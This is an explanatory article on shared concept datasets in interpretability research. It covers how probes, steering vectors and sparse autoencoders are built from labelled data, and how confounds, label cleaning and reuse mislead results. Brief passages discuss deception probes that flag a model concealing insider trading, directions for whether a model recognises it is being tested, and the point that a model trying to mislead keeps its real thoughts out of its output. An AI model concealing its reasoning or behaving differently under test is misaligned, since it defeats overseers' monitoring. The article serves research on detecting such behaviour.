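# Shared concept datasets in interpretability research and how they fail

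## Concept datasets, probes and why researchers share them

Interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network gets from its input to its output. A large language model turns a sentence into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and then predicts the next word. No engineer chose what those numbers mean, so researchers have to find out by testing the model. To learn whether it separates true statements from false ones, for example, they usually collect examples of both, run the model on them, and check whether the numbers differ.

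Researchers call such a property a *concept*, which can be anything that people can name and label in examples, from "is a lie" to "is about ambition". A *concept dataset* is a set of texts or images labeled for the presence or absence of one or more concepts. Good datasets take effort to make, so researchers reuse them, and the same few thousand sentences turn up in later papers, software packages and the tests used to rank new methods. The effects of this reuse on the research depend on how the datasets work, and one of them is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

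### From a list of cities to a probe

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked whether the LLaMA-2 language models represent the truth of factual statements. Every statement in their *cities* dataset follows the template "The city of [city] is in [country]." They took cities of more than 500,000 people from a public list, dropped city-states and cities that share a name, and wrote one true and one false statement for each remaining city. For example, "The city of Baghdad is in China" is labeled false, and "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" is labeled true. Sevastopol is an odd choice for a dataset of uncontroversial facts, because Russia annexed the city in 2014.

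They sampled the false countries at the same frequencies as the true ones. Otherwise a sentence ending in "China" would more often be true than false, because China has so many large cities, and a classifier could score well by using the last word. A feature that varies with the label in a dataset but is not the concept is called a *confound*.

The researcher then runs the model on each sentence. The model splits the sentence into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and at every layer computes a vector of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. One short sentence produces hundreds of activations, so the researcher has to choose which to use. Marks and Tegmark chose by experiment. They gave the model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true, then replaced single activations with the ones from the same prompt about Toronto. They looked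 for the activations whose replacement pushed the answer towards "TRUE". For the 13-billion-parameter model they chose layer 15, at the full stop. The right place differs between models. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, read layer 15 in the smallest of their Qwen3 models and layer 32 in the largest.

Every statement now has one vector $x$ and one label $y$, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict the label from the activation. A linear probe uses one weighted sum:

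$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{T}x + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $\theta$ holds one weight for each entry of $x$, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression chooses $\theta$ and $b$ so as to make the actual labels as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\,\big].$$

There is a cruder method that involves no fitting at all. Average the activations of the true statements to get $\mu^{+}$, average those of the false statements to get $\mu^{-}$, and subtract:

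$$\theta_{\text{mm}} = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

This is the difference-in-means vector. Whichever method researchers use to find it, $\theta$ is a *concept vector*, a direction in activation space that they take to represent the concept.

Logistic regression and difference-in-means can find different directions. Suppose the statements also vary in an unrelated property whose direction partly overlaps with that of truth. Logistic regression tilts $\theta$ away from the truth direction to cancel the interference, which helps it classify the statements in that dataset. Difference-in-means doesn't make this correction. When the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark add the correction by using $\sigma(\theta_{\text{mm}}^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means.

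They fitted each probe on a random 80% of a dataset and tested it on the other 20%. A probe that had merely memorised sentences would fail this test, but a probe that relies on a confound would pass, because the held-out sentences contain the same confound. Researchers therefore also run *out-of-distribution tests*, on examples that differ systematically from the training examples. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained only on number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary in the two larger models. The two kinds of statement share no obvious surface feature that would explain this result.

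### Reading a score

Many papers report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. If a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a chosen cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe classifies four of the six statements correctly, and with a cutoff of 0.35, it classifies five correctly.

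Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A value well below that means the probe has found a real pattern but ranks the examples in the wrong direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other truth datasets, so it ranked a false example above a true one roughly 72% of the time. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which probes from early layers sorted plain factual statements almost perfectly but had an AUROC near 0 once the statements contained "not". These probes probably detect something like whether two words belong together, which goes with truth in "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in "Paris is not in France".

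### Steering

Even a probe that passes every test shows only that the activations carry information about the label, not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises treating a probe as a source of hypotheses to confirm with other experiments. The usual follow-up is *steering*, in which researchers add the concept vector to the model's activations, or otherwise alter the activations along that vector, and observe the output.

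Marks and Tegmark added their truth vectors to the model's activations while it processed false statements about Spanish words. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means vector from the *cities* dataset scored 0.77 and the logistic regression vector from the same dataset scored 0.13, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. One dataset can therefore yield two probes with similar accuracy but very different effects as steering vectors.

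In the same experiment, a difference-in-means vector from text with no truth labels, only endings to which the model assigns high or low probability, scored 0.70. This may be because likelihood and truth are closely correlated among the Spanish statements. Either way, steering well on one dataset does not show that a vector represents truth, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

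### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what someone thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) starts from the other end. It is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } z_i = 0$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and $z_i$ measures how strongly the corresponding unit, called a *latent*, responds to the input. For example, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, uses about 64,000 latents to represent the 4,096-entry activation of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with 50 or 100 latents active at a time.

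Latents don't come with names, so researchers collect the texts on which a latent responds most strongly, show them to a language model and ask what the texts have in common. The answer, such as "legal clauses", is the *automatic label*. To grade the label, they give it to another language model, have that model predict the latent's responses on further texts, and correlate the predicted responses with the actual ones. Bills and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023 for the individual neurons of GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 of 307,200 labels scored 0.8 or better, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Procedures have improved since then, but an automatic label is still a guess based on a sample of texts.

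Researchers who use SAEs still need concept datasets. To find the latents related to spam, Tyagi and Heimersheim took labelled emails and kept the 1,024 latents whose average response differed most between spam and other emails.

### What researchers share

Research groups can share labelled examples, trained probes or vectors, software, and benchmarks with their scoring rules. These differ in how much they depend on a particular model.

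Labelled examples can usually be reused across models, since any language model can process the sentence about Baghdad. The exception is *on-policy data*, text that the studied model itself produced. For their honesty probes, Tyagi and Heimersheim used answers that Llama-3.3-70B gave under pressure to questions it had answered correctly when asked neutrally. Whether an answer counts as dishonest depends on how that model answers without pressure, so a new model needs new examples. *Off-policy data*, which come from people or other models, don't depend on the studied model in this way, but they may be less informative about how it behaves.

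A trained probe or concept vector belongs to one model and usually to one layer. Its weights apply to particular entries of that model's activations, and there is no reason to expect entry 300 to mean the same thing in another model. The same is true of SAEs, which are much more expensive to train. Qwen-Scope has separate SAEs for every layer of seven models. When Google moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained a new suite, which it released with *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The Qwen3 SAEs in Qwen-Scope cover the base models, so *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained another set for the versions that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions.

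Probing software can be used on many models, and it tends to include datasets. *probelab* is a small *probe library*, a reusable package for training and testing probes. It includes logistic regression, difference-in-means and steering tools, as well as truth and refusal datasets from earlier papers. A newcomer who installs it gets these datasets by default and would have to make an extra effort to use different ones.

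A benchmark defines a set of tasks and a rule for scoring methods on them. AxBench does this for steering and concept detection, and SAEBench does it for SAEs. The scoring rule may apply to any model, but the published scores apply only to the models and layers that were tested.

### The case for sharing

If two groups test two probes on two private datasets, nobody can tell whether the higher score comes from a better probe or easier data. A shared dataset removes that doubt and also saves money. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose building a dataset once for each concept and using it to train cheap probes on any new model, whereas an SAE needs costly training for each one.

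Sharing datasets also helps researchers build on each other's results faster. Azaria and Mitchell published a dataset of true and false claims, along with probes trained on such data. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that those probes failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark then took the company claims from Levinstein and Herrmann's files, added negated datasets of their own, and found that training on statements together with their negations made probes generalise better.

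Shared tests also expose weak methods, which may be the best argument for them. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and they ask for fair comparisons with strong baselines on tasks that the method's inventor did not pick. Feldhus and Kopf cite such a comparison by Smith and colleagues, in which SAEs, a popular technique, did worse than ordinary linear probes.

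### The worry

An error in a shared dataset recurs in every paper that uses it. Ten groups that use the same examples can therefore agree because of the same mistake. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if each group had written its own examples, because their mistakes would differ.

Garg (2026) gives examples of such mistakes in *How High Is 0.6?*. He trained classifiers on only the wording of several published datasets, without using a language model. On *cities* they scored 0.46, where guessing gives 0.50, so the care taken over countries worked. On the number comparisons from the same paper as *cities*, they scored 0.97 to 0.99. The numbers run only from fifty-one to ninety-nine, so a sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. A high score within those datasets is therefore almost no evidence that a model represents truth, and this holds for anyone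 who downloads them. Wording doesn't explain the transfer to Spanish vocabulary, because a wording classifier trained on the numbers does no better than chance there.

Other data did worse. Chen and colleagues had published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg got 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations using only the words. Language models had written the conversations as role-play and had been told to display the attribute, so the text itself revealed it.

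The pattern matters more when the concept involves safety. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained one of their probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, following a dataset by Zou and colleagues. The probe detected deception in settings quite unlike its training data, such as a model concealing insider trading. But *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) reports that it sometimes flagged completely honest answers as deceptive. Some reused datasets are also very small. One of the directions in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), meant to show whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, comes from 16 pairs of prompts by Hua and colleagues. With so few pairs, a quirk in two or three can shift the average.

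Correct labels do not remove the problem entirely. If many groups try many variants and each keeps whichever scores best on the same test set, part of the apparent progress comes from luck on that set. This is called *adaptive overfitting*.

However, Garg could find these flaws only because the datasets were public. A private dataset may be just as flawed without anyone knowing. So the useful empirical question is how often shared datasets mislead researchers and whether anyone notices in time.

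Evidence about how shared concept datasets fail comes from several sources. Papers' appendices and data repositories document *provenance*, meaning who or what wrote the examples and who checked the labels, but a careless record does not prove a wrong result. Theory can establish what a set of labels could show in principle, and how quickly a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, provided its assumptions hold. Experiments that change only the dataset or only the model can trace a change in the result to its cause. Audits of benchmarks measure whether scores are stable enough to support the rankings, while re-analyses test whether one disputed ranking holds under other reasonable choices. Retrospective studies from natural language processing and the rest of machine learning, where shared test sets have a much longer history, can show the effects of years of reuse. However, they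 mostly cover models that classify images and text, and a probe on a model's activations may not fail in the same way.

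## Documentary evidence on where the datasets came from

Most of the datasets that interpretability researchers share were made for other purposes. One of the best known was made to help computers tell similar birds apart, and another to study gender bias in software that sorts people by occupation. The original papers, and the software pages and appendices through which copies spread, show how the labels were made and how later users changed them.

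### Image datasets

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced Broden, a dataset for identifying what single units in an image-recognition network respond to. The MIT group needed pictures in which people had already outlined things such as lamps, legs and windows, so they pooled five existing collections (ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset). They reduced every label to an English word, merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and right, and removed labels with fewer than ten images. They then used software to label the colour of every pixel. A black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part therefore has three labels in Broden: cat, leg and black.

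The journal version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), gives a total of 1,197 concepts. Its category counts (468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts and so on) add up to 1,376, presumably because some words appear in more than one category. Coverage is very uneven, with an average of 38 images per scene and 59,250 per colour.

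To name a unit, the researchers run the network on every Broden image and mark the places where the unit responds most strongly, using a threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5% of locations. They compare the marked region with the labelled region for each concept:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both regions}}{\text{area inside at least one of them}}$$

The unit takes the name of the best-matching concept if this ratio, the intersection over union, is above 0.04. This cutoff is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels each would pass with an overlap of eight pixels. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed how many units got names but not how the networks compared. Five years later, *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reused Broden with the same 0.5% threshold and 0.04 cutoff.

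Broden can only name concepts it has labels for. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit which detects something else will score badly, and their comparison with human raters shows that a unit can also match a label that is only nearly right. People described one unit's images as "horizontal lines", but the method labelled it a crosswalk detector. In the fifth layer of the network they checked, raters accepted 71% of the names from Broden and 91% of the descriptions that other people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has too few words for simple colours and textures. Feldhus and Kopf object similarly to human-labelled text datasets, such as collections of beer and hotel reviews, because a fixed list of labels leaves out any concept that isn't obvious to a person.

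Still, a Broden label does describe a particular picture. The other standard image dataset lost this property when researchers cleaned it.

Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) described the dataset usually called CUB in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They collected 11,788 Flickr photographs of 200 bird species to help computers distinguish species that look alike. They took 312 yes/no attributes, such as a blue belly, from a website that helps people identify birds, and had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, label every photograph. They warned that attribute labels are more prone to error and subjective judgement than species names.

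Nine years later, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) put CUB to a new use in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their networks work in two steps. The first predicts a list of human concepts $\hat{c} = g(x)$ from an image $x$, and the second predicts the answer $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$ from those concepts alone. If such a network predicts a bone spur that isn't in the x-ray, a radiologist can correct that value and see how the predicted severity of arthritis changes. CUB suited this design because it had labels for both attributes and species.

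The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the majority label for that species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they applied it to all of them. They used 112 of the 312 attributes.

After the vote, a label such as "black wings" recorded what is typical of the species rather than what a worker saw in one photograph. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same 112 labels, even if the bird's wings are out of frame, and males and females get the same labels even where their plumage differs. A network that recognises the species can predict every label correctly without detecting any of the concepts in the image.

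Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species-level labels agree with the original labels for individual photographs on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Limiting the comparison to the labels workers were most certain of raises agreement only to 84%, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreement. A network that predicted concepts only from what is visible in each photograph should therefore match the species-level labels about 82% of the time. Koh and colleagues' networks matched them about 97% of the time, and the excess must come from recognising the species.

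Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to name the species from the original attribute labels, without the photograph. The best one was right 37.5% of the time, while concept bottleneck models often exceed 70%. They don't treat 37.5% as a ceiling, because only one worker labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and because a network may pick up degrees of evidence that a yes/no label misses. Their most direct evidence comes from a network that scores each concept from a small patch of the image. When they trained it on species-level labels, its strongest response fell on the right part of the bird for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because it mostly used the head to predict the other concepts too. With the original labels and no other changes, the figures were 59% and 46%.

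The cleaned version became the default anyway. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) calls CUB the standard dataset for these models and repeats the vote "following previous works", though it adds that the vote can make a model less fair. It also explains that the 112 attributes are the ones present in at least ten species.

*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also uses the 112 concepts, and its appendix contains what looks like a copying error. It ranks the concepts by mutual information, a measure of how much each one reveals about the species. For a yes/no label this can't exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, and it comes close only if the label applies to about half of the examples. Orange wings and spatulate (spoon-shaped) bills both score 0.676, which would require at least 40% of the examples to have each feature, but neither is common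 among birds. The most likely explanation is that the list of names is misaligned with the columns of labels. This wouldn't affect a model's accuracy, but anyone using the concepts to understand its decisions would see the wrong concept names.

### Text datasets

Researchers who study text had a shared set of probing tasks by 2018, when Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues introduced ten of them in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*. In each task, a classifier has to recover a simple property of a sentence, such as its length, from the vector that a network computes for it. They compared three kinds of network trained in eight ways. They kept the properties simple because the usual tests, such as sentence classification, are too complex to show what information a vector contains. There is little room to dispute a label like sentence length, since a program can count the words.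 Later datasets covered properties whose labels require either human judgement or a stand-in for it.

For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) searched sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for English lines that begin with two capitalised words followed by "is a" and the name of an occupation. They collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations. Taken literally, the search pattern would miss many people who write three names or whose surname includes "van" or "de". The authors acknowledge that people with online biographies differ from the workforce as a whole, but think this unlikely to undermine their findings about bias.

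The people in the dataset were not asked their gender. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) explains that the pronouns in each biography are used as a proxy. This works well for the original question, which was whether a classifier is less likely to recognise a surgeon if the text says "she", but less well for showing that a network represents gender, because a probe could succeed by detecting a pronoun. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses the biographies in this second way. It trains a sparse autoencoder on them, with names and pronouns left in, to find directions for gender in the text encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

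The copies also differ slightly in size. The original training set has 258,370 biographies, and the one in the Stable Diffusion study has 257,478. The difference of 892 is too small to matter much, but it suggests that more than one version is in circulation.

The true/false statements have a more tangled history. Azaria and Mitchell published theirs in 2023, on six topics. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) lists the sources:

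| Topic | Statements | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | SimpleMaps |
| Inventions | 876 | Wikipedia's list of inventors |
| Chemical elements | 930 | PubChem's periodic table |
| Animals | 1,008 | National Geographic Kids |
| Companies | 1,200 | Forbes list of the largest companies |
| Scientific facts | 612 | ChatGPT and human annotators |

To make false statements, Azaria and Mitchell mostly swapped in a value from elsewhere in the same source. This is easy and keeps the two classes similar, but it can produce flawed statements. One sample in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) reads "Narinder Singh Kapany invented the programming language (theoretical)." Kapany worked on fibre optics, and "(theoretical)" was presumably a note in another inventor's entry. The same note may also appear in a true statement about the right inventor,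 so it doesn't necessarily reveal the label. But it is unclear what it would mean for a model to represent the truth of that sentence. Another sample, "Silver is used in catalytic converters and some electronic components", is about half right, so neither label fits it well.

Published counts of the city statements differ. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) used a copy that Azaria and Mitchell provided before release, and reports 7,573 city statements after removing duplicates, about five times as many as in the table. Its counts for the other five topics match the table exactly. Two papers that report results on the city statements may therefore have used different sentences.

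Marks and Tegmark combined new statements with existing ones. They adapted Azaria and Mitchell's company claims and CommonClaim, a set of statements that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled as true, false or neither. From CommonClaim, they kept only the statements on which the labellers agreed. This gives cleaner labels but removes the claims that are hard to judge, so a probe that does well on the rest hasn't been tested on them.

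They were careful about balance. In one set they joined two city statements with "and". If each half were true half of the time, the whole would be true only a quarter of the time, so they made each half true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Then

$$P(\text{both true}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2},$$

and because they drew the halves independently, the truth of one carries no information about the truth of the other.

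Later datasets recombine this material. *Prompt-Guided Internal States* also uses a collection with 3,167 affirmative statements and as many negated ones, on topics that include cities, inventors and Spanish vocabulary. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) instead wrote new statements and added a third label, "neither", for claims about invented things that no model could have learned about. But its city statements come from GeoNames, where Marks and Tegmark also got their cities. A probe's success on both datasets is good evidence that it doesn't depend on one group's wording, but weaker evidence that the underlying list is accurate.

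### How copies spread

The obvious way to share a dataset is through a software package such as *probelab*. Its page names the papers behind the bundled data (Arditi and colleagues for refusal, Marks and Tegmark for truth), but gives no version, licence or known fault for any dataset. Its guidance on method is more careful, warning that the layer with the most accurate probe may not be the one that matters for the model's behaviour. It also describes a function that removes the probe's direction from the activations and measures how the output changes.

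*lmprobe*, a similar package, can also share activations. One researcher runs a large model on a set of texts and uploads the activations to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Others can then download a single layer with its labels and train a probe without loading the model. This saves a lot of computing, but it also lets someone publish a probe for a concept without reading any of the examples. The upload function takes a free-text description but has no field for who labelled the texts or how.

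The same package makes the most useful check easy, though users may not run it. With a few lines of code, a user can train classifiers on word counts or sentence length alone and compare them with the probe. Garg used essentially this test to show that the labels in the number comparisons can be predicted from such surface features.

Researchers sometimes copy a dataset from the appendix of an earlier paper. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a language model can notice when researchers add a concept vector to its activations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had reported that some frontier models can. Hahami and colleagues took their list of nouns ("Dust", "Satellites", "Trumpets") and 50 baseline words directly from the appendix of Lindsey's paper. To get a concept vector, they subtracted the average activation for the baseline words from the activation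 for the noun. They also had a language model write a second set, on abstract concepts such as betrayal, guided by examples from the same paper.

In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a vector at the first layer produced up to 97% apparent detection, but it pushed the model towards "yes" just as strongly when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater. The correlation between the two effects was 0.999. Copying Lindsey's nouns was useful here because it rules out word choice as the reason for the disagreement. The disagreement could still come from the model, which is much smaller than the ones Lindsey tested. The copied list can't show whether either result would hold for other nouns, and the second set doesn't fully settle this because its examples imitate the originals.

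### A modern dataset from start to finish

Language models now write many concept datasets, including Concept500, which AxBench uses. Abdelwahab and colleagues at the University of Toronto document the process unusually well. They built datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, using one version of GPT-4o for almost every step.

The researchers began by defining each concept. GPT-4o wrote examples with and without the concept, and the researchers labelled them independently. Whenever they noticed that they were relying on something the draft definition left out, they added it. After two or three rounds, they had defined ambition as a character's desire to achieve a goal, status or result through effort, skill or courage.

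Next they needed sentence structures unrelated to the concept. They split books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, into passages of one to three sentences and had GPT-4o discard those that were incoherent or not about people. This left 30,000 templates, which they can reuse for any concept.

GPT-4o then rewrote each template twice. One prompt told it to keep the order of subject and verb but make the concept obvious, and the other told it to make the text irrelevant to the concept. The setting changed every five examples, from the workplace to sports to social media. From the template "I want the girls to understand this," said Miss Anstice with decision, it produced this pair:

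- With ambition: "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently.
- Without ambition: "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty.

GPT-4o doesn't always do what the prompt asks, so the researchers used a second prompt to have it relabel every example. They revised this prompt until its labels matched human labels on more than 90% of at least 360 examples. They kept a pair only if its two halves got opposite labels, and removed pairs that explicitly mentioned the concept. For envy, they searched for the stems "env" and "jealous". If applied literally, the search for "env" would also remove every example containing "environment" or "envelope".

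They trained linear probes on 70% of each dataset, tuned them on 10% and tested them on the remaining 20%. They did this at every layer of seven models: Llama-3-8B, two sizes of Gemma 2 and four sizes of Qwen2.5. The accuracies below are for layer 15 of three of these models, with the probe applied to the last token.

| Concept | Examples | Human-labelled examples | GPT-4o's agreement with human labels | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
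|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 360 | 98% | 91% | 91% | 89% |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 500 | 92% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 600 | 92% | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| Envy | 15,350 | 471 | 93% | 95% | 93% | 90% |

When the researchers reduced the activations to 80 numbers, the ambition probes in the table still scored between 80% and 83%. When they randomised either the labels or the input tokens during training, accuracy fell to about 50%, which they take to mean that the probes aren't learning the concept by themselves. That seems right, but the control can't show whether the probes detect the concept or just the wording, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to both.

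Another result in the paper suggests that wording matters a lot. The researchers averaged the embeddings of all tokens in an example before the first layer of Llama-3-8B. Each token's vector there depends only on the token itself, so a probe on the average can only use which words appear. It still detected ambition with 87% accuracy. The prompt for negative examples may explain why. It required text irrelevant to the concept and excluded even its opposite, so the ambition dataset shouldn't contain many lazy people or failed attempts. Instead it pairs someone developing apps with someone sorting family albums, and a probe can classify many of the examples correctly by telling such topics apart.

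The researchers also ran a harder test, for which GPT-4o wrote 50 stories of 32 sentences for each concept. Only the two sentences linking the paragraphs express the concept. In Llama-3-8B, the average output of the ambition probe rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell afterwards. A running average of the activations did not show this pattern, so the probe does need the model's own processing in longer texts. However, GPT-4o wrote both the stories and the training examples, and the same classifier filtered the stories.

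In the democracy row of the table, the Llama probe agreed with GPT-4o's labels 96% of the time, while GPT-4o agreed with the human annotator only 92% of the time. Throwing out pairs without opposite labels probably removed some of GPT-4o's mistakes, so the labels in the final dataset may match the annotator's more than 92% of the time. But the probe's score measures agreement with GPT-4o, and some of that agreement could be on examples that GPT-4o mislabeled.

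Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o wrote every example from the same prompt, so the test examples resemble the training examples and the accuracies may be "slightly misleading". They checked only some samples to see whether it had followed the templates, and they say that subtler patterns may still reveal the label. They also acknowledge that the annotators were students and that some examples were matters of opinion.

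They argue for making many more such datasets so that operators can monitor models. With a probe for each of many concepts, an operator could cheaply watch what a model represents while it works. They considered having GPT-4o read the model's output instead, but rejected this because it was too expensive and because a model that is trying to mislead wouldn't put its real thoughts in the output. The datasets don't quite suit monitoring. The labels record whether a character in a text is ambitious or envious, so a probe trained on the ambition labels detects that the model is processing text about ambition. None of the four datasets tests whether the probe would also detect ambition in the model itself.

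### What the records leave out

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a standard document, as electronic components do. Its questions cover why the makers created the dataset, what it contains, including any errors or noise, how they collected and labelled it, which uses they advise against, what licence they distribute it under and who will maintain it.

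The Toronto paper documents much of this. It gives the prompts and definitions, the exact version of GPT-4o, and who did the labelling, and it states that the student interns among them were paid. It also reports agreement between annotators, which many papers leave out. Four people labelled the ambition and envy examples, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) But only one person labelled investigation and democracy, so we can't tell how far a second person would have agreed. The ambition and envy figures for GPT-4o are also slightly inflated, because the researchers first dropped the examples on which their annotators were unsure or divided, 37 of 397 for ambition and 29 of 500 for envy.

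The released files contain less information than the paper. Each concept file has two columns, one for the text and one for the label. No column records the template or setting behind an example, so a user who wanted to train on sports and test on politics would have to guess which examples are which. The paper describes the files without giving a licence or version number for them, although it discusses the licences of the books and models used to make them.

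CUB's documentation is thinner. Wah and colleagues combined five workers' clicks to locate each part of a bird, but they give no agreement figure for the attributes and don't say how many workers judged them. Caltech's page for the dataset lists no licence. It carries a prominent warning that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, a much larger image collection, so training a network on ImageNet may expose it to photographs in CUB's test set. There is no such warning about the attribute labels.

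A datasheet from 2011 couldn't have solved that problem, because Koh and colleagues didn't derive the labels most people now use until 2020, when they did so by vote. Garg's finding about the number comparisons likewise came three years after Marks and Tegmark released them, when other people's repositories already contained copies. Gebru and colleagues ask how a dataset's makers will publish corrections. But a correction at the original source only helps people using a copy if they can tell where it came from, and a cleaned or recombined version needs its own datasheet.

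## Theory of what a labelled dataset can show and what repeated use does to it

Researchers can get the wrong concept vector from a dataset even when its labels are correct and its documentation is thorough. A two-dimensional example can show how this happens.

### A confound in two dimensions

Suppose a language model's activation for a statement depends on only two things:

$$x = y\,u + 3z\,v$$

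Here $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The label $y$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The confound $z$, also +1 or −1, might stand for whether the words in the statement often occur together. The confound moves the activation three times as far as truth does. Half of the statements are true, and $z$ equals $y$ in 95% of the examples.

Among the true statements, $z$ averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the class means are

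$$\mu^{+} = u + 2.7v, \qquad \mu^{-} = -u - 2.7v.$$

Their difference points along $\theta = u + 2.7v$, and the probe's score for a statement is

$$\theta^{T}x = y + 8.1z.$$

The second term always outweighs the first, so the sign of the score is the sign of $z$. The probe is right on the 95% of examples in which $z$ equals $y$, but it is right only half of the time on new statements where $z$ is independent of $y$. The cosine between $\theta$ and the true direction $u$ is $1/\sqrt{1+2.7^2} \approx 0.35$, an angle of about 70 degrees.

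AUROC partly hides the failure. It falls from 0.9975 on the original dataset to only 0.75 on the new statements, because true statements score slightly higher than false ones with the same $z$. So a probe can appear to transfer moderately well even though its yes/no answers at the original cutoff are no better than chance.

More data from the same source would only bring the estimate closer to $u + 2.7v$. Breaking the correlation between $z$ and $y$ would help. If $z$ is independent of $y$ in the training data, it averages zero in both classes and the difference in means is exactly $u$.

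Logistic regression with no penalty on large weights finds $u$ in this example, because a probe along $u$ classifies every example correctly, while a probe along $v$ misclassifies the 5% in which $y$ and $z$ disagree. But researchers often add such a penalty, and a strong one pulls the solution back to $u + 2.7v$. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows, however, that least-squares probes without a penalty put much of their weight on directions in which the activations barely vary, and that changing the activations along those directions doesn't change the output as it should.

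The escape also depends on the absence of noise. If we add independent noise with variance 1 along both $u$ and $v$, a probe that uses only $u$ is right 84% of the time on both the original data and the new statements. A probe that uses only $v$ is right 95% of the time on the original data and 50% on the new statements. Any method that maximizes accuracy on the original data will therefore favor the confound. The covariance correction that Marks and Tegmark apply to difference-in-means does not help much, since it gives a direction of about $u + v$, which scores 95% on the original data and 54% once $z$ is independent.

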